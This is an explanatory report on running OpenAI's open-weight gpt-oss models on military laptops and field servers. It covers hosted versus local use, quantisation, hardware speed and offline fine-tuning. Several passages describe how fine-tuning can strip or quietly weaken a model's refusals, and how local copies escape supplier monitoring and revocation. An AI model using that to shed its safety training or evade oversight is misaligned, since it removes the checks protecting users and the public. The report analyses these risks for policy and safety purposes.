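# Open-Weight Language Models on Military Edge Hardware: Local Fine-Tuning, Safety and Control

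## What it means to run an open-weight model at the tactical edge

An open-weight language model is a text-generating program whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers, usually billions, that are set during training and determine what the model outputs. Armed forces and their contractors put such models on laptops, in vehicles and on small field servers so that soldiers can use them without an outside connection. The military calls this setting the tactical edge, meaning the units, vehicles and posts closest to the fighting, where connection, power and computing are scarce. A local model is one that runs on hardware the user's organisation holds, without connecting to a supplier.

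The language models most people know, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are closed. The developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model over a network. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from a Washington think tank, distinguishes open models from closed ones by whether their weights are widely available. A developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so "open-weight" is a more exact term than "open source".

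### Tokens, training and refusals

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the open-weight pair on which one contractor built a military model, have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A language model computes which token is likely to follow a string of tokens, adds one to the string and repeats this until the answer is complete. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Inference does not change the weights, so the file on the disk stays the same however many questions the model answers. The model seems to remember earlier parts of a conversation because the software feeds them back in with each new question.

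The model therefore has to process much more text than the question itself. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of serving military users from the cloud by assuming an average input of 10,890 tokens per question, made up of 7,890 tokens of earlier conversation, 1,000 of standing instructions and 2,000 of retrieved text. The paper comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds local models for the military. In retrieval, software looks up passages in stored documents and gives them to the model with the question. The gpt-oss models' knowledge ends in June 2024, so if the army has rewritten a manual since then, the model can use the new text only when retrieval supplies it. In EdgeRunner's program, the user selects a document, asks about it and gets an answer with links to the supporting passages.

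Unlike retrieval, which changes the model's input, fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned the smaller gpt-oss model on 1.6 million question-and-answer records that the company had generated from military documents and websites.

Safety training also shapes the weights. It is meant to make a model decline harmful requests and behave as intended. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training text for gpt-oss, then trained the models to decline requests for such things as illicit advice and to put the standing instructions at the top of a conversation ahead of what the user types. A refusal, in which the model declines to answer or act, is often the right outcome for a consumer product. But soldiers' ordinary work involves many questions that look alarming to outsiders, and FitzGerald and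 colleagues write that defence use "require[s] significantly different treatments".

An agent is a model that carries out tasks in steps by calling tools or giving commands. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, and the result comes back to the model as more tokens. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to search the web, run Python code and call any function a developer describes to them. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that one agent task, such as researching an intelligence briefing, takes 15 model calls and about 627,000 input tokens. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which a person reads before acting on it, an agent's wrong command may be executed before anyone sees it.

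### One question, two routes

Suppose first that a mechanic at a forward repair post asks a closed model in a supplier's cloud how to bleed a truck's brakes.

The supplier of a hosted model keeps the weights in its data centre. The mechanic's laptop holds a program and an account key. The program sends his question over the network to the supplier's servers, which have to read it to answer it. The supplier also runs a safety stack around the model, made up of classifiers (small programs that sort text into permitted and suspect), filters, logs and human review. Under OpenAI's published data rules for its developer interface, the logs may contain the prompt, the response and the classifiers' findings, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Customers can apply to have their content left out of the logs, but OpenAI may withdraw that exemption for particular models, with written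 notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

The model computes an answer and sends it back to the mechanic. If the link drops during transmission, the mechanic receives only part of the procedure or none of it.

The supplier of a hosted model may change it from one month to the next. OpenAI's standard services agreement of May 2025 allows the company to update the service periodically. If an update removes a material part of the functions, the customer has five business days to give thirty days' notice of termination. OpenAI may also limit or suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement or the company's policies, or to deal with a security emergency, and it may do so without warning where reasonably necessary. These are ordinary commercial terms, and a defence ministry can negotiate its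 own. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did so with OpenAI in February 2026. Even under negotiated terms, the customer still relies on a contract for access to a machine that the supplier holds.

Now suppose someone asks the same question on a laptop with no connection. Weeks earlier, somebody with a working connection downloaded the model's weights and copied them to the laptop, giving the unit its own copy. The gpt-oss weights, for example, are available from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. If the laptop belongs to an air-gapped network, one physically separated from all outside networks, the weights were brought in on a disk.

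The mechanic types his question. A program on the laptop (llama.cpp and Ollama are two common free ones) finds the relevant pages of the truck manual on the same disk, turns everything into tokens and runs the model. Nothing leaves the machine. OpenAI says on a help page that it does not receive or process what people send to self-hosted gpt-oss models unless they choose to share it. So only the mechanic, whoever administers the laptop and anyone who takes it from him can see the prompt. The software and its settings determine whether there is any record of the exchange. EdgeRunner's program, for example, has logging and export functions.

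This model has no safety stack unless the unit or its contractor installs one. OpenAI warns in its model card that some users "will need to implement extra safeguards" to replicate the protections of its hosted service. The company also publishes gpt-oss-safeguard, a separate pair of open-weight models that check text against a policy the holder writes.

Anyone who holds the model file can fine-tune it or rewrite its standing instructions, while OpenAI can do neither. Updates don't arrive automatically, so a fault the supplier has already fixed in its hosted models stays on the laptop until someone brings a new file. Only the people with the laptop can switch the model off. The OpenAI model card warns that determined attackers could fine-tune a released model to bypass its refusals, and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI also offers no help with debugging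 self-hosted systems.

Many arrangements fall between these two. Microsoft and Amazon host the gpt-oss models in their clouds, and customers who use them there are using an open-weight model but still sending their prompts to someone else's computers. A closed model can also run on a customer's own premises. Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* describes a system that OpenAI built for the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which does not need to connect to anything outside a secure perimeter. People debating military AI often conflate the question of who may copy the weights with the separate question of where the model runs.

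### Why the link fails

The case for running a model on a laptop rests on the claim that troops near the fighting will not be able to reach the cloud when they need it. Dan Tadross, a former Marine who heads public-sector work at the AI company Scale AI, gave Nextgov the example of jamming. In a war against an enemy with advanced electronic warfare, he said, "I'm not going to be able to radio back to mainland", or even to an advanced post. He suggested perhaps using a smaller model on a laptop or another edge device, so that a force would not have to take the data centre with it to the first island chain, the line of islands off the coast of East Asia.

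David Wiltse, the chief data and AI officer of US European Command, told Nextgov that his command had set up computing inside its own region, close to where troops would be. That installation is much larger than a laptop, and it suggests that "local" is a matter of degree. A patrol could still use a server in the theatre if the transatlantic link failed, but not if the connection failed over the last few kilometres between the server and the patrol.

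FitzGerald and colleagues add that an enemy can destroy the data centre or the network that leads to it. A commercial cloud service is efficient because it gathers all its users' requests in a few places, which become targets in wartime. They also point out that security rules bar classified material from public networks in both peace and war.

A model has to run on local hardware when the work is secret and the classified network does not reach the user, as can happen in a vehicle or on patrol. Secrecy alone rules out the public internet, but an analyst with a terminal on a classified network could still use a hosted model. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their AI on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, 2026).

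Tadross and the EdgeRunner team both work for companies with a commercial interest here, and neither gives figures on how often field links fail or for how long. Their argument can still hold if links work most of the time but fail at important moments, and an enemy with a jammer will try to choose those moments.

### The gpt-oss release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion weights. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, called the release long-awaited. According to the headline, OpenAI was keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret.

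OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed reasoning models of that year, on core reasoning tests, and that the smaller one gave results similar to the older o3-mini while fitting into the memory of a good laptop. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they compare gpt-oss with the models of 2025. By 2026 OpenAI's hosted models had reached the GPT-6 family, while a downloaded copy of gpt-oss stays as it was at release.

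OpenAI's open-weight models have a clear appeal for a defence contractor. The Apache 2.0 licence lets a company modify and sell them, subject to a usage policy, and OpenAI named governments among the intended users. The smaller model could call tools and ran on hardware that a unit might already own, with no fee for each query. FitzGerald and colleagues put the cloud bill for agent work at $6,273 per user per year, though their comparison leaves out the cost of the laptop, its power and the people who maintain it.

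A less obvious attraction is upkeep. CSIS had argued before the release that weights resemble the technical data an army needs to maintain an aircraft. If the manufacturer keeps that data to itself, no one else can do the repairs. The US Army once turned down a cheaper bid for a new assault aircraft because it did not meet the Army's requirements for open systems, and chose one that gave full access to the maintenance data. A military that holds a model's weights can likewise hire a different firm to retrain it when conditions change. EdgeRunner AI published its military version of gpt-oss-20b before the end of 2025.

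### Three open questions

Whether a model of this size is good enough depends on the task. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that the 20b model lags on tests of knowledge because it is small. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, it scored 42.5 against the larger model's 57.6, both at their highest reasoning setting. Fine-tuning is meant to close such gaps in a chosen field. EdgeRunner AI compared its version with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on four military test sets at three reasoning settings each, and counted three wins, two losses and seven ties. One of the losses was in combat medicine. The ties do not necessarily mean the models performed equally well. On the cyber test at the medium setting, the small model's error was 39 percent higher than GPT-5's, but this counted as a tie because 142 questions were too few to rule out chance. The company wrote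 the tests itself and keeps them secret, though it offers to let US military staff and civil servants audit them.

Suppliers have less control over how a model is used when it runs locally. OpenAI states that the gpt-oss models are not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease, while EdgeRunner AI lists battlefield medicine among the uses for its edge models. A cloud supplier that objected to a use could look at the logs, raise the matter and eventually suspend the account. With a local model, the supplier has a licence and a usage policy but cannot see what happens on the laptop. The commander gets a tool that no company can withdraw, but must also do the checking that the company used to do.

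The least settled question is whether the model still behaves safely after further training. Its refusals depend on its weights, which fine-tuning changes. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned it into versions that no longer refused requests in biology and cybersecurity, to see how dangerous they could become. The company concluded that they did not reach its "High" risk level. A contractor who trains a model on field manuals has no such aim, but may weaken the refusals without noticing. EdgeRunner AI checked for side effects with six public tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and resisting common misconceptions. It found one significant decline, in school mathematics at the lowest reasoning setting. None of the six tests measures whether the model still refuses the requests it should, and the team wrote that tests of refusals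 were still in preparation.

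## How a capable model fits on small hardware

A laptop needs enough memory to hold a model's weights and must move them to the processor fast enough to respond at a usable speed. Developers have four main ways to run a better model on the same machine. They can store each weight in fewer bits, use only some of the weights for each token, train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or improve the data and training for a given size. The gpt-oss-20b model is a convenient example because OpenAI published its dimensions and EdgeRunner AI timed it on a gaming card and two laptops.

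### Fewer bits for each weight

The memory that the weights take up follows from a short formula:

weight memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly train models with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, the 20.9 billion parameters of gpt-oss-20b would take 41.8 gigabytes (GB) of memory, more than the 32 GB on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card. At 4 bits per parameter, they would take about 10.5 GB.

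Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its weights. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the gpt-oss models use a format called MXFP4, which handles weights in blocks of 32. Each block has one shared scale, and the software rounds every weight to the nearest step on that scale: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. A weight of 2.6 on that scale becomes 3. The scale takes 8 bits, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight and brings the total to 4.25 bits.

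OpenAI quantised only the expert layers, which hold 19.12 billion of the weights and take up 10.16 GB by the formula. The other 1.79 billion weights add 3.58 GB if they stay at 16 bits. The total is 13.74 GB, or 12.8 in the slightly larger binary units OpenAI uses, which matches the file size the company reports. OpenAI says the model runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory. That is true, but it leaves only two or three gigabytes for the operating system, the conversation and everything else the user has open.

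Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses similar arithmetic to estimate the largest model a gaming card can hold. It allows 0.54 bytes per parameter, typical of 4-bit files, plus memory for the conversation and about 2 GB for the running software. On those assumptions, a 24 GB RTX 4090 holds about 27 billion parameters and a 32 GB RTX 5090 about 40 billion. A user can run a larger model by keeping some of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory, which slows the model down, or by rounding the weights more coarsely, which according to Epoch tends to reduce output quality considerably.

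The accuracy lost in going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights is harder to estimate for this model. OpenAI carried out the last stage of training with the quantised weights in place so that the model could adjust to the rounding. The published scores therefore already include any remaining loss, and OpenAI gives no scores for a 16-bit version for comparison.

At EdgeRunner AI, FitzGerald and colleagues instead expanded the weights to 16 bits, trained them, and rounded them back to MXFP4 with an Nvidia tool. They also tried training that accounts for the rounding, but their published results do not come from those runs. Their test scores also include the rounding loss, and they do not report a comparison of scores before and after rounding. The evidence therefore shows that a 4-bit model can score well, but nobody has shown how much better the same model would have done at 16 bits. To know how a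 model will perform on a laptop, a buyer needs scores for the exact compressed file on that laptop, because the uncompressed model could score higher.

### A few experts at a time

Nearly all current language models consist of a stack of layers. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains separate blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only some of them for a given token. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture of experts with 24 layers and 32 experts in each layer. A small component called the router scores the layer's experts for each token, the four with the highest scores process it, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. Training determines which tokens go to which experts, and nobody assigns an expert a subject.

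The model uses four of its 32 experts to process each token, so an eighth of its 19.12 billion expert weights, or 2.39 billion, are active at a time. The attention weights, which relate each token to earlier ones, add 0.64 billion, and the output layer adds 0.58 billion. The total is the 3.61 billion "active" parameters listed in OpenAI's model card.

The other 28 experts still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need them. A mixture of experts therefore saves time but doesn't reduce memory use. Epoch AI notes that such models perform better than dense models with the same number of active parameters, but worse than dense models with the same total. When memory is scarce, as on a gaming card with fast but limited memory, a dense model that fills the card may be the better choice. A thin laptop with slow memory benefits more from a mixture of experts.

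The larger gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts per layer, but still only four are active at a time. It has 5.6 times as many weights as the 20b model but only 1.4 times as many active ones. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an independent evaluation, measured 128 tokens a second for the larger model and 178 for the smaller on the same kind of data-centre hardware. The smaller model was therefore 1.4 times as fast, which matches the ratio of active weights. However, the evaluation lists eight active experts for the larger model where OpenAI lists four, so its hardware figures warrant some caution.

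### Memory for the conversation

A model needs memory for the conversation as well as for its weights. For each token processed, every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that it does not have to recompute them for the next token. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text.

Two design choices keep the key-value cache small in gpt-oss-20b. First, the model's 64 attention heads (units that process earlier text in parallel) share eight sets of keys and values. Second, half of the 24 layers use only the most recent 128 tokens, so their part of the cache stops growing after that. Each of the other 12 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, with 64 numbers in each. At two bytes per number, that is 2,048 bytes per layer, or about 25 kilobytes per token for all 12.

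EdgeRunner's average military question, with 10,890 tokens of input, would then need about 0.27 GB. The model's full context of 131,072 tokens would need 3.2 GB, bringing the total with the weights to 17 GB. A 16 GB machine cannot hold that alongside an operating system. A unit that wants to load several manuals at once needs a bigger machine, or software that quantises the cache as well as the weights. The test in *Is GPT-OSS Good?* stored the cache at 4 bits, and the 20b model's memory use peaked at 16 GB.

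Without the sharing and the short windows, the full cache would take more than 50 GB. Other models need more memory for their caches. Epoch AI assumed a cache of about 6.6 GB for 8,000 tokens when it estimated what fits on a card, while gpt-oss-20b needs about 0.2 GB for the same length. Epoch AI also warned that 20,000-token outputs would raise its figure to about 15 GB. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ a lot in how much text they can handle on the same laptop.

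### How fast the answer comes

To produce one token, the processor has to fetch every active weight from memory once. Usually it can do the arithmetic faster than the memory can deliver the weights, so memory sets the limit:

highest tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. Generating each token with gpt-oss-20b requires reading about 3.7 GB. The active expert weights account for only 1.27 GB of this. The 1.22 billion attention and output weights account for 2.44 GB, two thirds of the data read, although they are only a third of the active weights, because OpenAI left them unquantised at 16 bits.

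FitzGerald and colleagues timed the model with llama-bench, a tool that comes with llama.cpp. They do not give their machines' bandwidth, so the ceilings below use round figures for each class of hardware.

| Machine | Assumed bandwidth | Computed ceiling | Measured generation | Measured prompt processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 card | 1,800 GB/s | 485 tokens/s | 262 tokens/s | 10,944 tokens/s |
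| MacBook Pro, M4 Max | 500 GB/s | 135 tokens/s | 95 tokens/s | 1,659 tokens/s |
| MacBook Air, M3 | 100 GB/s | 27 tokens/s | 23 tokens/s | 365 tokens/s |

All three machines fall short of the ceiling, and the fastest falls short by the most. On the MacBook Air each token took about 43 milliseconds, of which reading the weights would account for 37. On the RTX 5090 each token took 3.8 milliseconds, of which reading would account for about 2.1. Memory rarely reaches its rated speed, particularly when the router picks different experts for each token. The processor also has to start many small operations in sequence in each layer and then choose the next token. On a faster card these delays shrink less than the reading time does, so they make up more of the total. FitzGerald and colleagues did not break the time down, so this explanation is an inference from the design. Some versions of the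 file also store the attention and output weights at 8 bits, which would cut the reading to about 2.5 GB per token, raise every ceiling by half and leave a larger gap to explain.

The experts reduce the amount of data the MacBook Air has to read for each token. A dense model of the same size and precision would have to read about 12.6 GB per token, which would limit the Air to at most eight tokens a second.

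Processing a prompt is much faster than generating an answer because the machine works on many tokens at once and uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. Arithmetic speed therefore limits prompt processing. The RTX 5090 was 30 times as fast as the Air at processing a prompt but only 11 times as fast at generating the answer.

FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that the laptops are slower than GPT-5 over the network (155 tokens a second) but fast enough for most uses. Whether they are fast enough depends on the use, so the times below divide the paper's token estimates for military work by the measured speeds.

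| Work | Tokens in / out | RTX 5090 | MacBook Pro | MacBook Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 10,890 / 2,625 | 11 seconds | 34 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| One agent task | 627,660 / 21,910 | 2.3 minutes | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| One round of background monitoring | 10,000 / 1,500 | 7 seconds | 22 seconds | 93 seconds |

A mechanic can wait two minutes for a brake procedure, but the Air is too slow for the agent work the paper assumes. The assumed 25 agent tasks per working day would keep it busy for more than 18 hours, and it could not keep up with background monitoring that runs every minute. These times are rough. Software can shorten them by keeping the cache between calls, which avoids processing the same text again. But FitzGerald and colleagues measured generation with short inputs, and a long context slows generation because the cache has to be read as well. The cheap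 laptop is suited to answering questions, while the agent work that makes up most of the paper's cost argument needs something closer to the gaming card.

### Power, heat and batteries

A processor turns all the electricity it uses into heat, and a machine in the field needs both a power supply and a way to remove that heat. FitzGerald and colleagues report only speed, not power draw, temperature or battery life.

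The energy used for an answer is the power draw multiplied by the time it takes. If the MacBook Air draws 30 watts while it works, an answer that takes 2.4 minutes uses 1.2 watt-hours, and a 60 watt-hour battery gives about 50 answers if the laptop does nothing else. The paper's 25 questions a day would use half the battery. A desktop computer with a gaming card might draw 600 watts, but it finishes in 11 seconds and uses about 1.8 watt-hours, which is of the same order. The gaming card's peak load rules it out for a patrol, because it requires a generator, a vehicle's electrical system or mains power, and a fan to carry the heat away. These wattages are illustrative, and a unit would have to measure its own machines.

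Short speed tests also overstate the speed a laptop can sustain, because a processor slows itself down when it gets too hot, and the MacBook Air has no fan to cool it. A test of a few seconds on a cool desk shows little about how fast the model will run forty minutes into an agent task in a closed vehicle in summer. Continuous monitoring makes the heat problem worse, because the MacBook Pro would be working for about a third of every minute, day and night.

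Smaller models also save energy. In *Is GPT-OSS Good?*, the 120b model used 2.6 times as much energy per completed response as the 20b, though on data-centre hardware. EdgeRunner AI is studying even smaller models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. By the memory formula, a 1-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes about half a gigabyte, which is small enough for a phone.

### Getting more out of the same size

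Quantisation and expert layers reduce the memory or computation needed to run a given model, while distillation and better training make a model of a given size more capable.

In distillation, a large model, the teacher, answers many questions, often writing out its reasoning. The developer then trains a smaller model to predict the teacher's text token by token. The smaller model does not have to discover the method itself, and it gains more of the teacher's ability than it would from its own training. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a much smaller 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. In scores that Epoch AI compiled, the distilled model got 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 32B, which was four months older, got 47 percent. The gain was smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and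 reasoning, where the score rose from 70 to 74 percent.

Over the following months, sizes stayed about the same while scores kept rising. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36 percent on GPQA Diamond in June 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 percent in July 2025. Scores rose because the newer models had better data and more training, and because many of them had learned to reason at length before answering. Developers may also have tuned some of them for particular benchmarks. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to do this, so the models' lag in real use may be longer than the scores suggest.

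Long reasoning can take many minutes on slow hardware. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b scored 37 percent at its lowest reasoning setting and 92 percent at its highest, almost level with the larger model's 93 percent. OpenAI reports that the small model uses an average of over 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem. At the measured speeds, that takes 76 seconds on the RTX 5090 and more than 14 minutes on the MacBook Air. A soldier can get faster answers by lowering the reasoning setting, but the model will be less capable.

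Reasoning also makes up for a model's smaller size better on some tasks than on others. The two gpt-oss models are less than a point apart on those mathematics problems, but on a knowledge test translated into Swahili, the smaller model scored 61 percent and the larger 72. In Yoruba, they scored 50 and 62 percent. OpenAI's closed o3 scored 86 percent in Swahili and 78 in Yoruba. Less common languages seem to need capacity in the model's weights, and retrieval helps much less with them than with missing facts. This matters to a force working with local partners.

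### How near is near-frontier?

An open-weight model is near-frontier if it comes within months of the best closed models on broad tests. The best-known estimate of this lag comes from Epoch AI, which in May 2026 put it at four months on average. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag is the average time between those two dates. It rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher than the earlier leading model.

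The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch thinks its estimate may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers could not have trained them on, and because the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude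 Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the result on long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and says the findings cannot be generalized to other capabilities.

Other tests give longer lags. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In October 2026, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index and was 6 to 7 months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. When the leading models are improving quickly, even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026, yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model already scored 60. The Decoder reports that British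 and American government testers found Kimi K3, a stronger open model than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks, still far behind the leading American models. The article's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason.

None of these leading open models fits on a laptop. Epoch scored Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus at 146, when the best open model, Kimi K2.6, had 152. It lists Qwen 3.5 Plus as the hosted version of a model with 397 billion parameters. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 214 GB, which requires seven RTX 5090 cards. Even gpt-oss-120b needs a data-centre card with 80 GB. The tests also allow a lot of computing. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. At the speed measured with the much smaller gpt-oss-20b, the MacBook Air would need more than three days just to read that many tokens.

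Epoch AI separately estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on one gaming card had a lag of 6 to 12 months. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over 7 on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. At the time, gpt-oss-20b scored 49 on the Artificial Analysis index and GPT-5 scored 69. Epoch used a GPQA Diamond score of 62 for gpt-oss-20b, while OpenAI reports 71.5 at the highest reasoning setting and 57 at the lowest, so a comparison that leaves out the setting can easily be off by several months.

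The evidence for 2026 is thin. By May, Epoch AI had not given an index score to gpt-oss-20b or Google's newer Gemma 4 31B. It did give 145 points to Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026. Flash is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, which would fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147 ten months earlier, so Flash was about ten months behind on the stricter test, compared with six months for the largest open models. The leading closed model at Flash's release was nearly 12 points ahead. The estimate is rough because the plausible range for Flash's score runs from 141 to 151, and Epoch tested the hosted model rather than a 4-bit copy on a card.

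The largest open-weight models in 2026 could fairly be called "near-frontier", but they need a server. On the evidence, a model that runs on one gaming card appears to be about a year behind the frontier, and a thin laptop can't hold as large a model as the card can. A year is a long time in this field, but a specialised model may not need to catch up on every subject. EdgeRunner AI claims parity with GPT-5 only on military tests.

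The gap may not close quickly. Osman (2026), an advocate of local AI, forecasts in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* that a single RTX 5090 will run a model of GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 on par with a closed model from December 2025. If Osman is right, the RTX 5090 will reach that level around the end of 2027, about two years after the closed model did.

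## How a model is trained further without a network connection

A model that runs on a laptop and trails the frontier by a year can still do well in a particular field if someone trains it on that field's documents. Anyone who has the weights can do this without involving the supplier. Training requires the weights, text to learn from, a training program and enough computing power. Once the machine has these, it can train the model without a network connection.

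### One training step

Suppose a repair unit wants its model to know the brake procedure for its own trucks. A technician writes a question and the correct answer, and the program turns both into tokens. The model reads the question and the start of the answer, then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program checks how much probability went to the token that really does come next and computes the loss:

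loss = −ln(probability of the correct next token)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. The program averages the loss over the tokens of the answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. Together, these rates of change make up the gradient. A part of the program called the optimiser then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. The program repeats this with the next batch of examples.

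Only the supplier of a closed model can run this procedure on it. FitzGerald and colleagues note that OpenAI and Amazon offer fine-tuning through their own interfaces. The customer sends the examples to the supplier, which keeps the altered weights, so a unit whose examples are secret can't use these services. With an open-weight model, users can do all the fine-tuning on their own machines with free programs such as Axolotl, which EdgeRunner AI used.

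### The memory that training needs

Training takes far more memory than inference. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and with a standard optimiser each weight needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight itself at 16 bits, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy that accumulates small changes, and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. A model with 21 billion weights therefore needs 336 GB, which would take eleven RTX 5090 gaming cards to hold. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results that the program keeps while it works backwards through the layers.

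An adapter avoids most of this cost. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the model's matrices, the large tables in which the weights sit:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is the frozen matrix and W' is the matrix the model uses after training. B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, called the rank, and α is a fixed number that scales the addition. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent of the number in W. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before when training starts.

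The frozen weights need no gradients or running averages, and they can stay quantised. The program unpacks each block of weights when it is needed and then discards the unpacked copy. The following comparison assumes rank-16 adapters on all the attention matrices of gpt-oss-20b, which would have about 8 million trained numbers.

| What memory must hold | Full fine-tuning of 21 billion weights | Adapter on quantised gpt-oss-20b |
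|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 42 GB | 13.7 GB |
| Trained numbers added by the adapter | none | 0.02 GB |
| Gradients | 42 GB | 0.02 GB |
| Precise copy of the trained numbers | 84 GB | 0.03 GB |
| Running averages | 168 GB | 0.06 GB |
| Total | 336 GB | about 13.9 GB |

The figures in both columns exclude the memory needed for intermediate results, which grows with the length of the training texts. A 32 GB gaming card has room for these results alongside an adapter, but a 16 GB laptop has almost none.

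The finished adapter is also easy to move. Stored at 16 bits per number, this one would be a 16-megabyte file, which a one-megabit-per-second radio link could deliver in about two minutes. The full model would take about 30 hours on the same link. A laptop can also keep several adapters beside one base model and switch between them. EdgeRunner, the vendor, says its platform did this with an earlier model of 24 billion weights, offering adapters for jobs such as logistics, maintenance and combat medicine (Military Embedded Systems, *AI assistant for warfighters is now in beta for military users*, 2025).

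An adapter this small has limited room for new facts. Its eight million numbers amount to five for each of EdgeRunner AI's 1.6 million training records. A higher rank, or adapters on the expert layers as well, would give more room but use more memory. FitzGerald and colleagues describe their aim as "knowledge injection" and trained the full model. They report no adapter runs, so their paper doesn't show how much of the benefit an adapter would have provided.

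### Data centre, field server or laptop

Sites without an outside network connection can differ greatly. A secure data centre may have no external link but still contain hundreds of processors joined by a fast internal network. EdgeRunner AI trained on a cluster of this general type, using software that spread each run over several servers. A data centre can also bring together documents from many units, which a single post can't.

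A server in a command post or vehicle might hold a few graphics cards and could train adapters for a 20-billion-weight model, or all the weights of a much smaller one. EdgeRunner AI is studying models with 1 billion weights. Training all the weights of such a model would take 16 GB at 16 bytes per weight, plus working memory, so even one gaming card could do it.

*Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) describes a modest civilian test of fine-tuning on hardware of this sort, a pair of small Nvidia machines. The researchers turned 77 warnings from CISA, the US cyber security agency, into 375 short conversations. Some asked for a summary of a warning, and others asked which attack techniques it mentioned or whether it mentioned a given one. The researchers kept 37 conversations out of the training set, but nearly all of these drew on warnings that also appeared in the training conversations.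 They therefore treat the 37 as a test of recall, and they designed a later round with attack techniques that were absent from the training data. The experiment is evidence that a small pair of machines can run the procedure, but it did not test training in isolation, because the machines were linked by Tailscale, a service that connects computers privately over the internet.

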